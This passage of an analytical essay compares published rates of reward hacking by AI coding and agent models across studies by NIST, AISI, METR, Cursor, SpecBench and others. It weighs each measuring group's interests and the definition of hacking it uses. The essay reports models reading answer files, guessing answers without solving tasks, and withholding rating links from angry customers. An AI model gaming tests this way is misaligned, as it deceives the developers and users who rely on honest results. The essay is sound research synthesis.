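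Alibaba's Qwen team has no evident stake in existential risk either. Its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents that built practice environments for a coding model exploited "superficial verification shortcuts", so the team had to filter out checks that didn't work. According to Rogero, the report also compares the model's benchmark scores during training with and without a blocker for reward hacking. This is good evidence that hacking is a practical problem in commercial training, but comparing scores doesn't show what share of runs involved it.

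Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to a rate. The developers counted keywords associated with one kind of cheating while training a Qwen model, and found that attempts could become more frequent as training continued. They also say they repeatedly confirmed that their own model doesn't hack at all, though they have an interest in reporting that result.

The table sets some of the reported rates beside the interests of those who measured them.

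| Measured by | Position | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | US government agency | 0% to 1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, depending on the model |
| AISI | UK government body that studies risks from advanced AI | 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 |
| METR | Evaluator concerned with catastrophic risks | 0.7% to 100% for o3, depending on the tasks |
| Zhong and colleagues | University and AI company | 1% to 92% for GPT-5, depending on the prompt |
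| Thaman | Independent researcher | 0% to 13.9% on standard tasks, depending on the model |
| Transluce | Research group that studies AI behaviour | Just under 2% of real sessions for each kind of severe case |
| Jain | Company selling coding tools | 63% of one model's successes |

The groups agree that current models hack, but disagree on how often. The rates don't obviously follow the interests of the groups that measured them, since one of the lowest comes from METR and one of the highest from Cursor. They vary much more with the prompt or task than with the group doing the measuring. There are so few studies, and so little overlap in their tasks, that a modest bias could still go unnoticed.

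The researchers agree more on what makes hacking more likely. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason at length, and gaming rose in all four, by 32% to 170%. Thaman, who has no evident stake, also found more hacking in models whose training relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

Both studies started from the same model, DeepSeek V3. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that its reasoning version, R1, gamed tasks 56% more often. Thaman compared V3 with R1-Zero, a related version trained by reinforcement learning alone, and found a rate of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, about 23 times as high. Both studies found an increase, but they differ greatly on its size. Thaman cautions that V3 and R1-Zero differ in more than reinforcement learning.

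### What each group counts as a hack

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about people losing control of AI, ran the 2025 chess study that Summerfield and colleagues criticised for counting moves that were merely unexpected. The study resembles ImpossibleBench because the models had practically no chance of beating Stockfish honestly. A researcher who expects cheating could inflate the count of suspicious moves, but couldn't inflate the count of altered boards because anyone can check it.

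*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested five models on tasks including adaptations of the chess test and one of METR's tasks. Again, o3 hacked by far the most. The post is a useful check on Palisade and METR, but it isn't very independent, because many people on LessWrong share the two groups' concerns and a single AI model judged the runs.

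METR also had cases that were hard to classify. On one task, o3 often assumed wrongly that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as hacking because the habit probably came from hacking during training, but acknowledged that it is unclear whether trying to read answers that don't exist is cheating. It left another task out of its count because nobody could tell whether the models were breaking a rule on purpose or had forgotten it.

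*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest definition of reward hacking. The researchers gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The researchers measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

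Zhao and colleagues say this program wasn't a deliberate hack and deliberate exploits were rare. Most programmers would probably call it unfinished. It arguably fits the usual definition of specification gaming, but Krakovna would have excluded it from the master list as a poor solution. A reader who doesn't distinguish poor solutions from deliberate exploits could take a high SpecBench score as evidence of deliberate hacking.

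Zhao and colleagues' interests don't seem to explain the definition. They work at Weco AI, and three of them helped develop AIDE, one of the search methods in the study. Yet they report that AIDE once chose a program that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones over an earlier version that passed 43% of the hidden tests.

Cursor's figures depend on the definition too. Opus retrieved a known fix in 63% of its successes but lost only about 16% of its successes when it couldn't, so it could apparently have solved most of those problems anyway. Even 16% may overstate its reliance on known fixes, because the restrictions also cut off legitimate uses of the internet. Programmers often look up published fixes, and Jain accepts that some tests should allow it. The 63% therefore measures how often a benchmark success involved looking up the answer. That matters a lot to anyone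 comparing models, but it is weaker evidence that Opus was doing something its users wouldn't want.

The measured rate of reward hacking can depend heavily on whether researchers count attempts or successes. In one set of security puzzles, NIST found that all 14 models it examined tried at least once to guess the answer without solving the puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts at the puzzles. None of the guesses worked, so counting only successes would give a rate of zero.

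A scoring formula can also produce a small rate when there is no gaming. In one of the eight settings built by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a customer service model is supposed to give every customer a link for rating it. The gaming rate is how much more often it withholds the link from angry customers than from friendly ones, with negative differences counted as zero. If a model withheld the link from half of all customers at random, tests with 100 conversations of each kind would give an average rate of almost 3%, because negative differences couldn't cancel out positive ones. This can't explain the high rates in other settings, but a low rate in this one may not reflect gaming.

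### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's survey

Rogero's survey of September 2026 is a modern equivalent of the early lists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published it, has an unusually clear stake because it campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, which it expects to cause human extinction. The survey combines recent incidents with results from many of the studies above, so readers can compare its selection with the originals.

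Rogero's numbers are accurate but mostly high. Rogero reproduces METR's table of prompts, in which o3 planned to hack in 70% to 95% of runs on one task, but leaves out the 0.7% that METR found across HCAST. Rogero also includes Cursor's 63% without the much smaller fall in the score, and cites Thaman's finding that 72% of hacks came with an explicit written rationale without mentioning that no model hacked in more than 13.9% of standard runs. NIST's counts are missing. A reader who knew the subject only from Rogero would probably expect far more cheating than someone who had read the original studies.

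Some of the survey's evidence still has no denominator. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 made two successful and sixteen failed attempts to recover a benchmark's answers, but doesn't give the total number of runs. The claim that models "increasingly cheat on tests" comes with a series of incidents from February to July 2026. The incidents are real and some are serious, but more people were running such tests and looking for cheating, so the series, like the dates on the master list, can't establish that the rate is rising.

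The survey includes results that don't help its publisher's case. It gives Transluce's figure of nearly 2% for severe cases in real sessions. It reports that Opus 4.6 tried to hack about 80% of the time on one set of tasks, but specifies that this was an early version of the set. Most importantly, it describes results as "mixed" on whether more capable models hack more often. A campaigner who wanted only to alarm people would have left this out, because the argument for catastrophe is stronger if gaming gets worse as systems improve.

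The studies conflict on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues generally found that they do, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Jain found the same trend, except among GPT models. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, with weaker models showing larger gaps. AISI, which the survey doesn't discuss, saw no clear trend and thinks that how a developer trains a model matters as well as the model's raw ability.

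The studies conflict partly because they define hacking differently. SpecBench counts unfinished software as hacking, so weaker models will look worse because they are worse programmers. In Cursor's study, hacking means finding a published answer, which more resourceful models are better at. Thaman's results don't depend on either definition, and they support AISI's explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, but Opus hacked in none of its standard runs and o3 hacked in 11.8%.

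The difficulty of the work may matter more than the ability of the model. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, which took more work to complete honestly but offered the same opportunities to cheat, and the hacking rate rose for all 13 models. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Opus 4.5, though the increase for Opus 4.5 is small enough that it could be chance. People tend to give more capable models harder work, so hacking could become more common in practice even if each new model hacked less than the last on any given task. A benchmark with fixed tasks would miss that increase.
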